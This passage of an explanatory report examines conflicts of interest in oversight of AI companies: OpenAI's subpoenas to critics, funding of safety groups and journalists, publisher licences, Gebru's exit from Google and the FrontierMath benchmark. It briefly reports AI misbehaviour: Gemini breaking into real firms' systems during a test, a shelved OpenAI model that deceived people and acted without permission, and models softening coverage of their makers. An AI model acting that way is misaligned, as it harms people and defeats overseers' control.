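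At least one OpenAI employee publicly objected to the subpoenas. Joshua Achiam, who led the mission alignment team, wrote that "this doesn't seem great" and that he was possibly risking his whole career by saying so. In February 2026 OpenAI dissolved his team, calling the move a routine reorganisation, and made him its chief futurist.

### What it costs to refuse

Encode and The Midas Project won in a narrow sense, since they withheld most or all of what OpenAI had asked for. Encode found lawyers who worked for free, which Calvin thinks saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. The Midas Project had taken in less than $75,000 in the previous year, and a dispute that OpenAI could easily afford might have used up much of that. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that fighting the subpoenas would cost the groups about as much as complying, and that OpenAI could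 have shown good faith by offering to pay their legal fees.

A group of one or three people also has little staff time to spare. The subpoenas arrived while legislators were debating SB 53 and the attorneys general were deciding whether to approve the restructuring. Calvin kept quiet about his until Newsom had signed the bill, because he did not want a fight between Encode and OpenAI to distract from it. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation similarly complained that the press ended up writing about subpoenas when the restructuring was the more important story.

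The threat to sources is harder to measure. *The OpenAI Files* drew on confidential conversations with former OpenAI staff, and the records of the open letter held private information about its signatories. Many former employees had felt free to criticise the company for little more than a year, since it withdrew the threat to their equity. An engineer deciding in late 2025 whether to talk to Johnston would have known that OpenAI had recently demanded Johnston's correspondence. Johnston successfully refused, which helps, but he could not promise the next source that a court would always agree with him.

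Afterwards Johnston tried to buy legal insurance, and every insurer he approached turned him down. At least one cited the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. The others may have had different reasons, since a tiny organisation that accuses rich companies is a poor risk anyway. In Landymore's *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics’ Houses With Threats and Demands*, Johnston describes making a group uninsurable as a way to restrict its speech. Nobody has shown that OpenAI intended this. But without insurance, The Midas Project would have to pay for the next legal dispute out of its own small income.

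### Why laws against SLAPPs do not help much

Many American states, including California, have laws against SLAPPs (strategic lawsuits against public participation), which people bring mainly to burden a critic. Under California's law, someone sued over what they said on a public issue can ask the court early on to strike the claim. The plaintiff must then show that the claim would probably succeed. If they can't, the court dismisses it and makes them pay the critic's legal fees. In California's state courts, the request also generally stops the plaintiff from demanding documents until the court rules on it.

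All of this requires a claim that a judge can strike out, but OpenAI did not sue Encode or The Midas Project or accuse them in court of any wrongdoing. The case was also in federal court, where federal rules govern subpoenas.

Those rules give outsiders some protection, because lawyers must take reasonable steps to avoid burdening them and a court can penalise lawyers who don't. The constitutional right to associate freely also protects some political messages. In *Perry v. Schwarzenegger* (2010), which concerned the campaign for California's ban on same-sex marriage, the federal appeals court for the western states held that a party seeking a campaign's internal messages must show that they are highly relevant and the request is carefully tailored. The Encode staff's internal discussions of strategy would probably qualify for this protection. Encode's messages to legislators or former OpenAI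 employees are less clearly internal, and Calvin most wanted to protect those.

A group has to know about these protections and pay someone to invoke them, and it usually can't recover the money if the other side drops the matter. States could partly fix this by extending the fee rule to subpoenas that seek a critic's records, but Congress or the federal judiciary would have to do the same for federal cases like Musk's.

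### Donors with stakes in Anthropic

OpenAI's question about who pays its critics was fair, even if a subpoena was a poor way to ask it. AI safety groups in general, though, have larger financial ties to Anthropic than to Musk.

The field's biggest funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It mainly distributes the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and has funded Redwood Research, Apollo Research and the Center for AI Safety. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and led it for years, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined Anthropic in 2025. When Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, it disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela and shared a house with her brother Dario, then a researcher at OpenAI.

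Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. He also co-founded the Future of Life Institute and finances much of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports many small AI safety groups. Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave the institute its largest gift. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, has advised Musk's company xAI for a token salary.

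Anthropic also gave $20 million of its own money in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI regulation. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, and once the company's shares trade publicly, they and their employees could become some of the largest donors to the groups that judge it. METR, which refuses gifts from employees of frontier developers, will then be turning down much more money than it does now.

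David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, argued in October 2025 that Anthropic was using fear of AI to obtain regulations that suited it. His argument is close to Stigler's theory of why industries acquire regulation. SB 53 fits it in one respect, because Anthropic endorsed the bill and Encode helped write and promote it. SB 1047 fits less well, because Encode and the Center for AI Safety's political arm sponsored that bill while Anthropic asked for major changes in July 2024 and gave it only cautious support after legislators had weakened it.

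The record of individual groups is mixed too. In March 2025 The Midas Project found that Anthropic had removed from its website the safety commitments it made under President Biden, and TechCrunch reported the finding. The group has not produced an "Anthropic Files" to match its work on OpenAI, although Anthropic was never a charity trying to end its nonprofit control. The Future of Life Institute's safety index of summer 2025 gave Anthropic the best overall grade, a C+, and gave OpenAI a C. Its reviewers gave no company better than a D for its plans to keep control of highly capable AI.

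An index may rank Anthropic first because the index's founder invested in the company, or because Anthropic is somewhat more careful than its rivals. A better test would compare how groups with and without Anthropic-linked donors responded to similar conduct at several companies. The examples show that these groups do criticise Anthropic, but not whether they do so as readily as they criticise OpenAI.

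The funders and groups have given partial answers. Moskovitz has said that he moved his Anthropic stake into a nonprofit vehicle, so any gains will go to charity. He will not profit personally, but if Anthropic prospers, there will be more money for the groups his foundation supports. *The OpenAI Files* states that no competitor of OpenAI, including Anthropic, funded or influenced it. A small group can offer little more without publishing its full list of donors, and some donors want anonymity to avoid legal demands like the subpoenas.

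Cultural capture is probably a bigger risk here than money, because many people at Anthropic, the groups that criticize it and the foundations that fund those groups have known one another for a decade. A grant officer who thinks Anthropic is the responsible developer may sincerely prefer projects that examine other developers.

### What the groups changed

In May 2025, three months before Johnston's subpoena, OpenAI abandoned the most contested part of its plan and announced that the nonprofit would keep control. It said it had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the two attorneys general. The restructuring went through on 28 October. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26 per cent of the company and appoints its directors.

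The attorneys general also obtained conditions. The company's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholder returns, on safety and security questions. The nonprofit's safety committee can stop the release of a model. These terms are much closer to what the campaigners wanted than the December 2024 plan, which would have made the nonprofit a rich charity with no control over the business.

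It is hard to say how much of this the campaigners caused. Former employees, Musk's lawsuit and the attorneys general's own lawyers also pushed in the same direction, and only the attorneys general could refuse approval. But the coalitions gave the attorneys general legal arguments and evidence that the public cared. OpenAI's mention of civic leaders suggests that the company noticed the campaign.

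Some of the groups consider the result weak. The foundation and the company have largely the same directors, and Bell told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that this "does not speak to independent decision-making". OpenAI is now a public benefit corporation, a business that must weigh a public purpose against profit. A speaker in a Lawfare discussion pointed out that no court has ever held such a company to its purpose, and that normally only shareholders can sue. The attorneys general can choose to enforce the conditions, which are more definite than the public purpose.

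The result is clearer for SB 53. The exemption OpenAI requested would have covered most of the law's requirements. The version Newsom signed lets a federal standard replace California's only for reporting safety incidents, and only if state officials approve it.

In February 2026, weeks after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without the safeguards that OpenAI's own published framework required for a model with such strong hacking skills. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that can also act on their own for long periods.

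## News organisations with financial ties to AI companies

Much of what the public knows about OpenAI's exit papers, subpoenas and dismissals comes from journalists, and many of their employers now have financial ties to AI companies. Field's article on the subpoenas appeared in The Verge, whose owner, Vox Media, licenses its articles to OpenAI. The reporter who wrote the NBC News story was paid by a charity that one of the subpoenaed groups had helped to fund. Unlike some outside evaluators, a newspaper does not need OpenAI's permission to publish, but financial ties could still make its editors less inclined to investigate the company.

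### What AI companies pay for

A content licence lets an AI company train models on a publisher's articles, or quote and summarise them in answers to users. News Corp, which owns The Wall Street Journal, signed the largest one reported so far, with OpenAI, in May 2024. Newsday reported that neither company would discuss the deal's value, but the Journal said it could exceed $250 million over five years. The terms below come from Everything-PR's *Publisher AI Licensing Deals* (2026), a tracker on a public relations website. The parties have not confirmed most of the sums.

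| Publisher | AI company and date | Reported terms |
|---|---|---|
| News Corp (The Wall Street Journal, The Times of London, New York Post) | OpenAI, May 2024 | More than $250 million over five years |
| News Corp | Meta, March 2026 | Up to $50 million a year for at least three years |
| The New York Times | Amazon, May 2025 | $20–25 million a year |
| Axel Springer (Politico, Business Insider, Bild) | OpenAI, December 2023 | About $13 million a year for three years |
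| Financial Times | OpenAI, April 2024 | $5–10 million a year |
| Associated Press | OpenAI, July 2023 | Two years, sum undisclosed |
| The Atlantic; Vox Media | OpenAI, mid-2024 | Several years, sums undisclosed |
| Axios | OpenAI, January 2025 | Three years, sum undisclosed |

Only about one in five deals on the tracker has a dollar figure, so readers usually cannot tell how much an outlet stands to lose.

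Smaller newsrooms are more likely to receive grants. In July 2026 OpenAI promised $5 million in cash and $3 million in credits for its technology over two years to the American Journalism Project, which supports nonprofit local news, according to Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026). A similar gift in 2023 paid for grants to 31 newsrooms. Engadget's *OpenAI and Microsoft are funding $10 million in grants for AI-powered journalism* reports that the two companies each put $2.5 million in cash and $2.5 million in credits into a programme that pays for AI specialists at local news organisations. In September 2026 OpenAI began giving more than 400 free ChatGPT subscriptions to students and staff at two leading journalism schools (OpenAI, 2026).

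Advertising is a looser tie than licensing, since an advertiser can leave after one bad story, whereas a licence normally runs for years. *Machine Gods*, a podcast about AI companies, belongs to its two hosts, but the American public broadcaster NPR distributes it and sells the sponsorships. NPR's executives hope the podcast will attract new sponsors as well as new listeners, according to NHPR's *'Machine Gods,' NPR's new podcast about AI, is a unique business deal* (2026). The Atlantic's chief executive, Nicholas Thompson, hosts Atlantic Re:think's *The Most Interesting Thing in AI*, which appears in the sponsored section of the magazine's website.

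Publishers also depend on AI companies for readers, because many people now ask chatbots questions they would once have typed into a search engine. Digiday's *What The Washington Post's deal with OpenAI says about the future* describes a shift in licensing deals from training data towards what appears in AI search. In OtterlyAI and PressRanger's *AI Licensing Deals Study* (2026), pages from publishers with an OpenAI licence received 48 per cent more citations in ChatGPT than pages from other publishers. Both firms sell marketing tools, and OpenAI's partners are mostly large, well-known publishers that ChatGPT might have cited more often anyway, so the licence probably accounts for less than the full 48 per cent. Some newer contracts pay publishers according to how often an AI product uses their articles, so a developer could cut a publisher's income by adjusting its software, without cancelling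 the contract.

Publishers have lost this kind of funding before. Columbia Journalism Review's *Journalism Zero* describes how Google and Facebook built up expensive programmes for news organisations when governments were threatening to regulate the two companies. Within a couple of years, Google had reduced its support and Facebook had withdrawn.

### OpenAI buys a talk show

On 2 April OpenAI (2026) announced that it had bought TBPN (Technology Business Programming Network), a talk show that the entrepreneurs John Coogan and Jordi Hays broadcast live for three hours every weekday. Semafor's *OpenAI's talk show acquisition points to the industry's image problem* (2026) cites a reported price in the "low hundreds of millions" of dollars. That is a high price for a company of eleven people with about 70,000 viewers an episode, but its guests have included the chief executives of Meta, Microsoft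 and OpenAI.

OpenAI promised that TBPN would choose its own guests and make its own editorial decisions. The show reports to Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, who told Semafor that the agreement includes this promise. According to Axios' *OpenAI acquires tech talk show TBPN* (2026), Altman did not expect the hosts to go any easier on OpenAI, and said he would help with that by making "occasional stupid decisions".

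Other terms of the deal make the promise harder to keep. Lehane's job includes looking after OpenAI's public image, and the TBPN team will help with the company's communications and marketing. The deal also ends TBPN's advertising business, so the hosts will depend on OpenAI for their income. The advertising business earned $5 million in 2025 and the team expected $30 million in 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Sam Altman's OpenAI just bought popular talk show TBPN*.

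The Decoder's *OpenAI decides the best way to fight critical AI coverage* argued that a media outlet cannot be independent if it reports to a company's communications department. OpenAI has answered such doubts by saying that large companies have long owned newsrooms, citing Bloomberg News as an example. But when Michael Bloomberg ran for president in 2019, Bloomberg News announced that it would not investigate him or his Democratic rivals.

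Much like Archibald Armstrong, TBPN's hosts can now tease the man who pays them only for as long as he tolerates it. Hays welcomed the sale as a move "from commentary to real impact" on how people understand AI, which suggests that he no longer sees himself mainly as a commentator. Comparing TBPN's coverage of the Hugging Face attack with that of an unconnected business channel would show more than either the promise or the doubts about it.

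### Whether the money softens coverage

No published study appears to compare coverage of AI companies by news outlets that license content to them with coverage by outlets that do not. The closest is *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), which grouped American outlets by political leaning and counted their articles on different kinds of AI risk. The mix of risks differed significantly between the groups.

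Researchers could do the same with licences, but simply comparing outlets that signed deals with outlets that didn't would mislead them. OpenAI chose its partners on criteria it has not explained, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Licensing deals, litigation raise raft of familiar questions*, and those partners may have covered AI differently from other outlets before they signed. It would be better to track coverage at the same outlets from before their deals to after them, and compare any change with changes at outlets that never signed.

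In The Decoder's *OpenAI partners with Axios in latest media deal*, the journalism professor Jeff Jarvis calls OpenAI's payments essentially hush money, and "pure lobbying" to prevent more copyright lawsuits. The evidence on whether they prevent lawsuits is mixed. The Brazilian newspaper Folha de S.Paulo ended its case when it signed a deal with OpenAI in May 2026, but Newsday and The Seattle Times, which OpenAI and Microsoft had chosen for grants, sued both companies that September.

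The Wall Street Journal provides some evidence about coverage, having broken two stories about failures at AI companies in September 2026, more than two years into News Corp's licence. On 18 September it reported that Google's Gemini model had broken into the systems of three real companies during a security test in May. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) noted that Google had until then been one of the few AI developers that had not disclosed such a lapse. Ten days later the Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due out in October. According to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, tests showed that the model deceived people more than its predecessor did and went ahead with tasks without asking permission.

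Neither story tested the licence very hard. Everything-PR lists AI deals between News Corp and OpenAI, Meta and Apple, but none with Google, so the Gemini story put no known deal at risk. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, discussed Astra's failings with the Journal on the record, and a company can present holding back a faulty model as responsible. The Journal's later investigation of the October dismissals was a harder test, because it gave three former employees plenty of room to dispute OpenAI's account.

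These stories show that a newspaper with an OpenAI licence can still publish damaging reporting about OpenAI. They cannot show that licences have no effect, because outsiders don't see when an editor drops a story or holds it for another month of checks.

The Journal is also unusually hard to influence with money. Its owner, News Corp, takes in more than $8 billion a year, so the $50 million a year from OpenAI is well under 1 per cent of its revenue. The money is a larger share of profit, since the articles already exist, but the contract runs for five years, so OpenAI has little chance to punish the paper for a single story.

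Pressure would be greater when a deal is close to renewal. Axel Springer's three-year deal should run out around the end of 2026, so its outlets Politico and Business Insider are worth watching. Pressure would also be greater where an AI company pays for particular jobs. OpenAI helped pay for Axios to open newsrooms in Pittsburgh, Kansas City, Boulder and Huntsville, and reporters there have more to lose than the Journal's do.

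Other publishers with OpenAI licences have run severe criticism too. The New Yorker, whose owner, Condé Nast, signed a licence in August 2024, published a 16,000-word investigation of Altman in 2026, with a title about whether people could trust him. Its reporters discussed it in *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026). The Atlantic's technology editor, Damon Beres, described his employer's deal in print as a "devil's bargain", according to GZERO Media's *Publishers are cashing in on AI*. Vox is a less clear case, because it ran Piper's articles on the exit papers shortly before Vox Media announced its licence.

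These outlets are therefore very unlikely to ban criticism altogether. But these articles are memorable because they are critical, and they are weak evidence of how the outlets write their thousands of routine reports on new products, where a slightly gentler tone would be easy to miss.

AI companies may also influence how readers encounter a story after publication. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) tested how 21 models from seven AI companies discussed 206 negative news stories about those companies, using 25 prompts. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek tended to treat their own makers' controversies more favourably than other companies' models did. The cause is unknown, and nobody has shown that the companies intended it. But a reader who asks ChatGPT about the Journal's investigation of OpenAI may get a milder version than the Journal printed.

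### The New York Times and its lawsuit

The New York Times, by contrast, has a financial interest in criticising OpenAI. In December 2023 it became the first major publisher to sue OpenAI and Microsoft for using its articles without permission, and it reportedly wants billions of dollars in damages. In January 2026 the judge upheld an order for OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations as evidence, but the case had not reached trial by November. An article that makes OpenAI look careless might make the company keener to settle, though it would not prove copyright infringement. The Times also sells articles to Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic.

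The Times's reporters would not share in any damages from its lawsuit against OpenAI, and a false story would embarrass the paper in front of the judge. The lawsuit is therefore a poor reason to dismiss what they write about OpenAI, though it does justify wanting a second source. If the Journal's own sources confirmed the Times report that two employees had warned OpenAI's executives about weak monitoring, a reader could be more confident in it, because the Journal's owner earns money from OpenAI while the Times is suing the company.

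The two owners' positions partly overlap, however, because News Corp is suing two other technology companies, Perplexity and Brave, over their use of its articles. Its chief executive, Robert Thomson, called OpenAI and Altman "principled partners" in 2024, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI strikes a deal to license News Corp content*. His message in November 2026 to developers that refused to pay was "we'll sue you", according to Everything-PR. News Corp and the Times both want developers to pay for journalism, so their papers' agreement on copyright is weaker evidence than their agreement on safety.

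### Reporters paid by AI safety donors

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism pays reporters, mostly early in their careers, to work in established newsrooms for several months. Bloomberg, Time, The Verge, the Los Angeles Times and NBC News have taken its fellows. The center had seven fellows in 2024 and 16 in 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* lists Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute among the center's funders, so part of the center's money comes from people with stakes in Anthropic. The guide also lists the newsletter Transformer as a Tarbell project.

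After NBC published its story on OpenAI's subpoenas in October 2025, OpenAI complained privately to the broadcaster. Tani (2025), in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, reports that the company objected to the story's funding, not to the reporting itself. Tarbell had paid the story's author, and one of Tarbell's donors, the Future of Life Institute, was among the groups OpenAI had subpoenaed. NBC then added a disclosure to the article.

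OpenAI was right that readers should have known about this connection, and NBC should have told them at the start. But the connection gives little reason to doubt the story, because The Verge also reported the subpoenas, their recipients described them in public, and Kwon defended them on OpenAI's behalf.

Tarbell says a strict firewall separates its funding from its fellows' work and that it never directs coverage, assignments or angles. People familiar with the arrangements at Bloomberg, NBC and Vox Media told Tani the newsrooms' own editors supervise the fellows. Coefficient Giving says it has no part in decisions about coverage.

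A firewall like this can stop a donor from changing an article, but donors still influence how many reporters cover the dangers of AI. The Washington Examiner pointed out that NBC took on its fellow a month before it announced major layoffs. Outside money can therefore keep one subject well staffed while the rest of the newsroom shrinks, which is a mild form of the agenda-setting that experts fear from AI companies. This is not necessarily bad, since AI companies employ far more publicists than Tarbell employs reporters.

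Tani found that the fellows had produced scoops, some of them critical of Anthropic, but he advised editors to think carefully before accepting reporters from an organisation with a point of view. Semafor, where he works, had briefly taken a fellow but ended the arrangement without publishing any of the fellow's work.

### What protects reporters, and what they cannot see

Established newspapers and magazines separate their business staff from their journalists. In Long Lead's *Running on AI*, Thompson describes The Atlantic's "very firm rule of church and state" and says he has no idea each day what the magazine will publish. The editor, Jeffrey Goldberg, reports to the board, not to Thompson, so a chief executive who wanted to please OpenAI could not simply order a kinder article.

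Thompson's podcast has put some strain on this separation. Tani (2026), in *CEO's podcast sparks tensions atop The Atlantic*, reported that it had caused friction at the magazine. Staff complained that Thompson's interviews with guests such as Altman undercut their own efforts to book them, according to an extract in Owens, *The Atlantic's CEO enters his influencer era*. Owens thinks the podcast is harmless because Thompson tells listeners that he works outside the newsroom. The podcast probably does no harm to the magazine's articles, but a guest who can choose between a reporter and a chief executive with sponsors to please can easily avoid the harder interview.

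Disclosure can help readers judge ties that a newsroom cannot remove. In a conversation broadcast by NPR (2026) about the midterm elections, Casey Newton, co-host of *Machine Gods*, began by saying that his fiancé works for Anthropic. Axios ended its article on OpenAI's grants with a note about its own deal with the company. These disclosures let readers adjust for possible bias, but they don't reveal which questions a reporter decided not to ask.

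The law also helps reporters protect their sources. California's constitution bars courts from holding journalists in contempt for refusing to name a source, and most other states offer some protection, though federal courts are less predictable. A reporter therefore has stronger legal grounds for resisting a subpoena than Johnston had at The Midas Project, and usually has an employer with lawyers.

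However, these rules protect reporters from courts but do not protect sources from their employers. OpenAI did not need to subpoena The Information over its report on Astra's design, because OpenAI could question and dismiss its own staff. California's SB 53 does not protect an employee who takes a warning to a newspaper, and the federal bill would not either.

This matters because reporters depend heavily on leaks. They cannot enter OpenAI's offices or search its logs, and formal interviews are a poor substitute. In October 2026, for example, an OpenAI publicist interrupted a podcast interview when the host asked Altman about a woman who had killed herself after talking to ChatGPT (James, 2026, *OpenAI Publicist Interrupts Sam Altman Question On Suicide*).

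The Gemini story shows that journalism can get a company to disclose an incident, but may do so late. Irregular, the security firm that ran the test, told Google about the break-ins at the end of July. Google disclosed them in mid-September, when the Journal asked, according to Anews' *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (2026). Google said that the model had stopped each intrusion once it identified the systems as real, and that the break-ins had caused no harm and did not warrant public disclosure. The Journal had no right of access and could ask only once it had learned enough about the break-ins, but Google then admitted them within days.

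Even a genuine leak may be misleading, because the leaker chooses what to pass on. The METR and Redwood investigators could sample the agents' messages to estimate how much evidence they were missing, but a reporter with three leaked documents can't.

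## Researchers paid by the companies they study

Unlike a reporter, a researcher on a company's payroll can often learn what the company knows by asking a colleague, but usually needs the company's approval to publish it. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's Ethical AI team, which had about a dozen such researchers. Gebru was known for a study showing that face recognition was less accurate on women and people of colour.

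Timnit Gebru's team at Google had some influence on products. Simonite (2021), in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*, reports that the team helped persuade Google to limit a face recognition service to identifying public figures and to offer it only to vetted media customers. Microsoft and Amazon sold theirs for almost any use. But nobody from Gebru's team was invited when 40 Google employees met in September 2020 to discuss the future of large language models, the technology later used in ChatGPT.

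### The "Stochastic Parrots" paper

That month Gebru began a paper on those models with Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington. They called it "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" because they thought the models imitated language without understanding it. The paper contained no new experiments. According to MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020), the draft described four risks:

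- Training the models uses a great deal of electricity and money, which favours rich organisations.
- The training data is too large for anyone to check properly for racist or sexist material.
- Work on these models takes effort away from systems that might understand language.
- The models' fluent text makes it easy to fool people.

Most of this was already familiar to specialists, but Google was using one such model, BERT, in its search engine.

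In late November, Megan Kacholia, a Google executive, gave Gebru a week to withdraw the paper or remove her own name and those of several colleagues. Kacholia gave Gebru's manager a list of objections and told him to read it aloud to Gebru but not send it to her. According to the list, the paper was too bleak, and Google had designed its own uses of the models to avoid the problems.

Gebru wrote a six-page reply, then offered to take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more open process for later papers. Otherwise, she would leave once she had prepared her team. The same day, she sent an angry email about diversity to an internal list for women in Google's AI division. The next night, Kacholia rejected the offer and ended Gebru's employment immediately, saying that parts of the email were inconsistent with what Google expected of a manager.

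Jeff Dean, Google's head of research, gave the company's account in a message to staff, which Platformer printed in full in *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. He wrote that the authors had shared the paper a day before the conference deadline, although Google required two weeks for review, and had submitted it without waiting for comments. He said reviewers then found that it left out recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. According to Dean, Gebru had said she would resign unless Google met her conditions, and Google accepted her decision.

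Dean had known about the paper since October, when he told Gebru that he would learn from reading it, and she had also told Google's communications staff about it. The formal review may still have started late, as Dean said. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said that reviewers had checked his papers for sensitive material but never for the quality of the literature review. Authors can usually add missing citations in a revision, and Gebru had asked what to revise.

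Gebru says that Google fired her, and Google says that she resigned. She had threatened to leave, but at a later date and only if Google refused her terms, so "fired" seems closer to what happened. She had clashed with managers for years over the treatment of women and Black employees, and some colleagues found her hard to work with. An outsider cannot tell how much the paper contributed to her removal and how much those disputes did. However, Google ordered the paper withdrawn before she sent the email it objected to.

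The conference accepted the paper and published it in March 2021, despite Google's attempt to suppress it. It lists four authors, including one as "Shmargaret Shmitchell". According to a note in the paper, seven people wrote it, but some had to remove their names because of their employer. Bender did not work for Google and could publish under her own name.

### After Gebru left

Mitchell believed that discrimination had played a part in Gebru's removal. She wrote a program to search her work email for notes she had kept on such incidents. Google suspended her in January 2021, and her union said it was concerned that the suspension was retaliation. Google fired her on 19 February and said that she had removed confidential business documents and other employees' private data (Kahn, 2021, *Google fires another co-lead of its A.I. ethics research group*).

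OpenAI's dismissals in 2026 raised much the same problem. An employee who suspects wrongdoing has an obvious reason to copy company files, which the company has a legitimate interest in preventing. Google had commissioned a review of Gebru's departure too, but Axios' *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (2021) notes that the company did not release the findings.

Google then put its responsible AI teams under one executive and told researchers to expect firmer guidance on the company's priorities. Projects on sensitive or commercial topics would need more input from lawyers and product teams. Google had already introduced a "sensitive topics" review in 2020, which was meant to keep papers from causing legal or regulatory trouble, according to Reuters (2021). Nicholas Carlini, a Google researcher, complained in an internal email that company lawyers had changed a paper on language models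 to play down the problems it reported and remove references to Google's technology.

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports a former OpenAI employee's description of a similar system. Policy, communications and legal staff checked papers and blog posts for anything unflattering, and researchers avoided projects they did not expect to pass this review. Such avoidance is harder to notice than an order to withdraw a paper, because the paper is never written.

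### Gebru's own institute

Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) on 2 December 2021, a year after she left Google. DAIR's *Timnit Gebru Launches Independent AI Research Institute* (2021) lists the Ford and MacArthur foundations, the Kapor Center and the Open Society Foundation as funders. Tech Brew (2021) reported that DAIR began with $3.7 million. The Rockefeller Foundation added nearly $200,000 the following March, according to its *Grants to Black in AI and DAIR* (2022).

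DAIR needed no company's permission to publish, but Gebru did not think foundation money had made her safe. She wrote in The Guardian that the technology leaders who push out people like her also control much of philanthropy. If she offended a funder, she and her colleagues could lose their jobs. DAIR therefore planned to earn some of its income from consulting, which would make it less dependent on foundations but more dependent on clients.

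Having several funders, as METR does, is probably better protection against capture. DAIR also gave up access and influence that money could not easily replace. At Google, Gebru's team could question the engineers who built a product and sometimes persuade managers to restrict it. From outside, she would mostly have to study what companies released.

### OpenAI's mathematics benchmark

A company can also pay an outside organisation to create the test by which the public judges its models. In November 2024, Epoch AI, a nonprofit that measures AI progress, announced FrontierMath, a benchmark (a standard test for comparing models) made up of hundreds of original problems from more than 60 mathematicians. Epoch kept the problems unpublished because a model trained on the answers could repeat them without being able to do the mathematics.

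On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved just over 25 per cent of the FrontierMath problems. Earlier models had solved less than 2 per cent. The same day, Epoch added a line to its research paper thanking OpenAI for its support. Many of the mathematicians still did not know about the arrangement. It became widely known in January, when a contractor for Epoch pointed out in a forum post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, that the first four versions of the paper had not mentioned OpenAI.

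Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them all. OpenAI had all the questions and solutions except the solutions to 50 problems, which Epoch was still finalising. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the result, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. OpenAI's competitors therefore could not study the test as OpenAI could.

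Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised. He said that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. In a later statement, Epoch took more of the blame. The contract required Epoch to get OpenAI's permission before naming the company publicly, but it did not stop Epoch from telling contributors that an AI company was paying, and Epoch had told only some of them.

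Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had promised only in a "verbal agreement" not to train models on the problems. The title of Meyer (2025), *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*, quotes Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic of AI companies, who accused OpenAI of staging the o3 presentation to make itself look closer to human-level AI than it was. An OpenAI researcher replied publicly that the company had not trained on the problems or used them to guide o3's development.

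A developer that owns a test can benefit from it even while keeping a promise not to train on it. The developer could run many small experimental models on the problems and keep the design changes that raised the score. Contributors who worried that AI was advancing too fast particularly disliked this possibility, because they had thought they were helping to build a warning system.

### Epoch's safeguards and corrections

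Epoch's main safeguard was the set of problems it held back, but its first explanation was confusing. Besiroglu wrote as if the set already existed, while Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said it was still in development. Glazer believed OpenAI's score, but in a comment quoted by The Decoder he said Epoch could not vouch for it until it had run its own test. The economist Paul Romer complained in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* that OpenAI would still receive the questions in the held-back set. His objection was reasonable, since a company with the questions could hire mathematicians to work out the answers.

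Epoch did better with Tier 4, a later set of especially hard problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, OpenAI had 28 of the 48 problems with their solutions, while Epoch held back the other 20. Across two runs, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems at least once, including five of the 20 held back (25 per cent) and three of the 28 OpenAI had (about 11 per cent). If OpenAI had trained the model on its copies, one would expect a higher rate on those 28. The result is some evidence that it did not, but eight solved problems are too few to settle the matter, and the two groups may differ in difficulty.

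The original o3 score has a fairly innocent explanation too. When Epoch tested the version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025, it scored about 10 per cent. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* says OpenAI's 25 per cent was probably an upper bound, from a version that used more computing power than the one customers received. OpenAI had said the previous December that it used aggressive computing settings to get that score. The 25 per cent figure was still a poor guide to what customers would get, but it does not show that OpenAI cheated.

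FrontierMath also contained many errors, which Epoch did not correct until 2026. In May, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. In the corrected version, released on 12 June, Epoch fixed 135 problems and removed 12, which together made up 42 per cent of the benchmark, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. Every model's score rose, but the ranking stayed similar. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at the top of the corrected benchmark, so owning the benchmark had not guaranteed OpenAI first place.

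### Why the hidden sponsor still mattered

In December 2024, readers who saw a surprising score did not know that the company being tested had paid for the test and kept a copy of it. Had they known, most would have trusted the score less than one from a private, independent test. It later turned out that they might not have needed to discount it much, but they could not have known that at the time.

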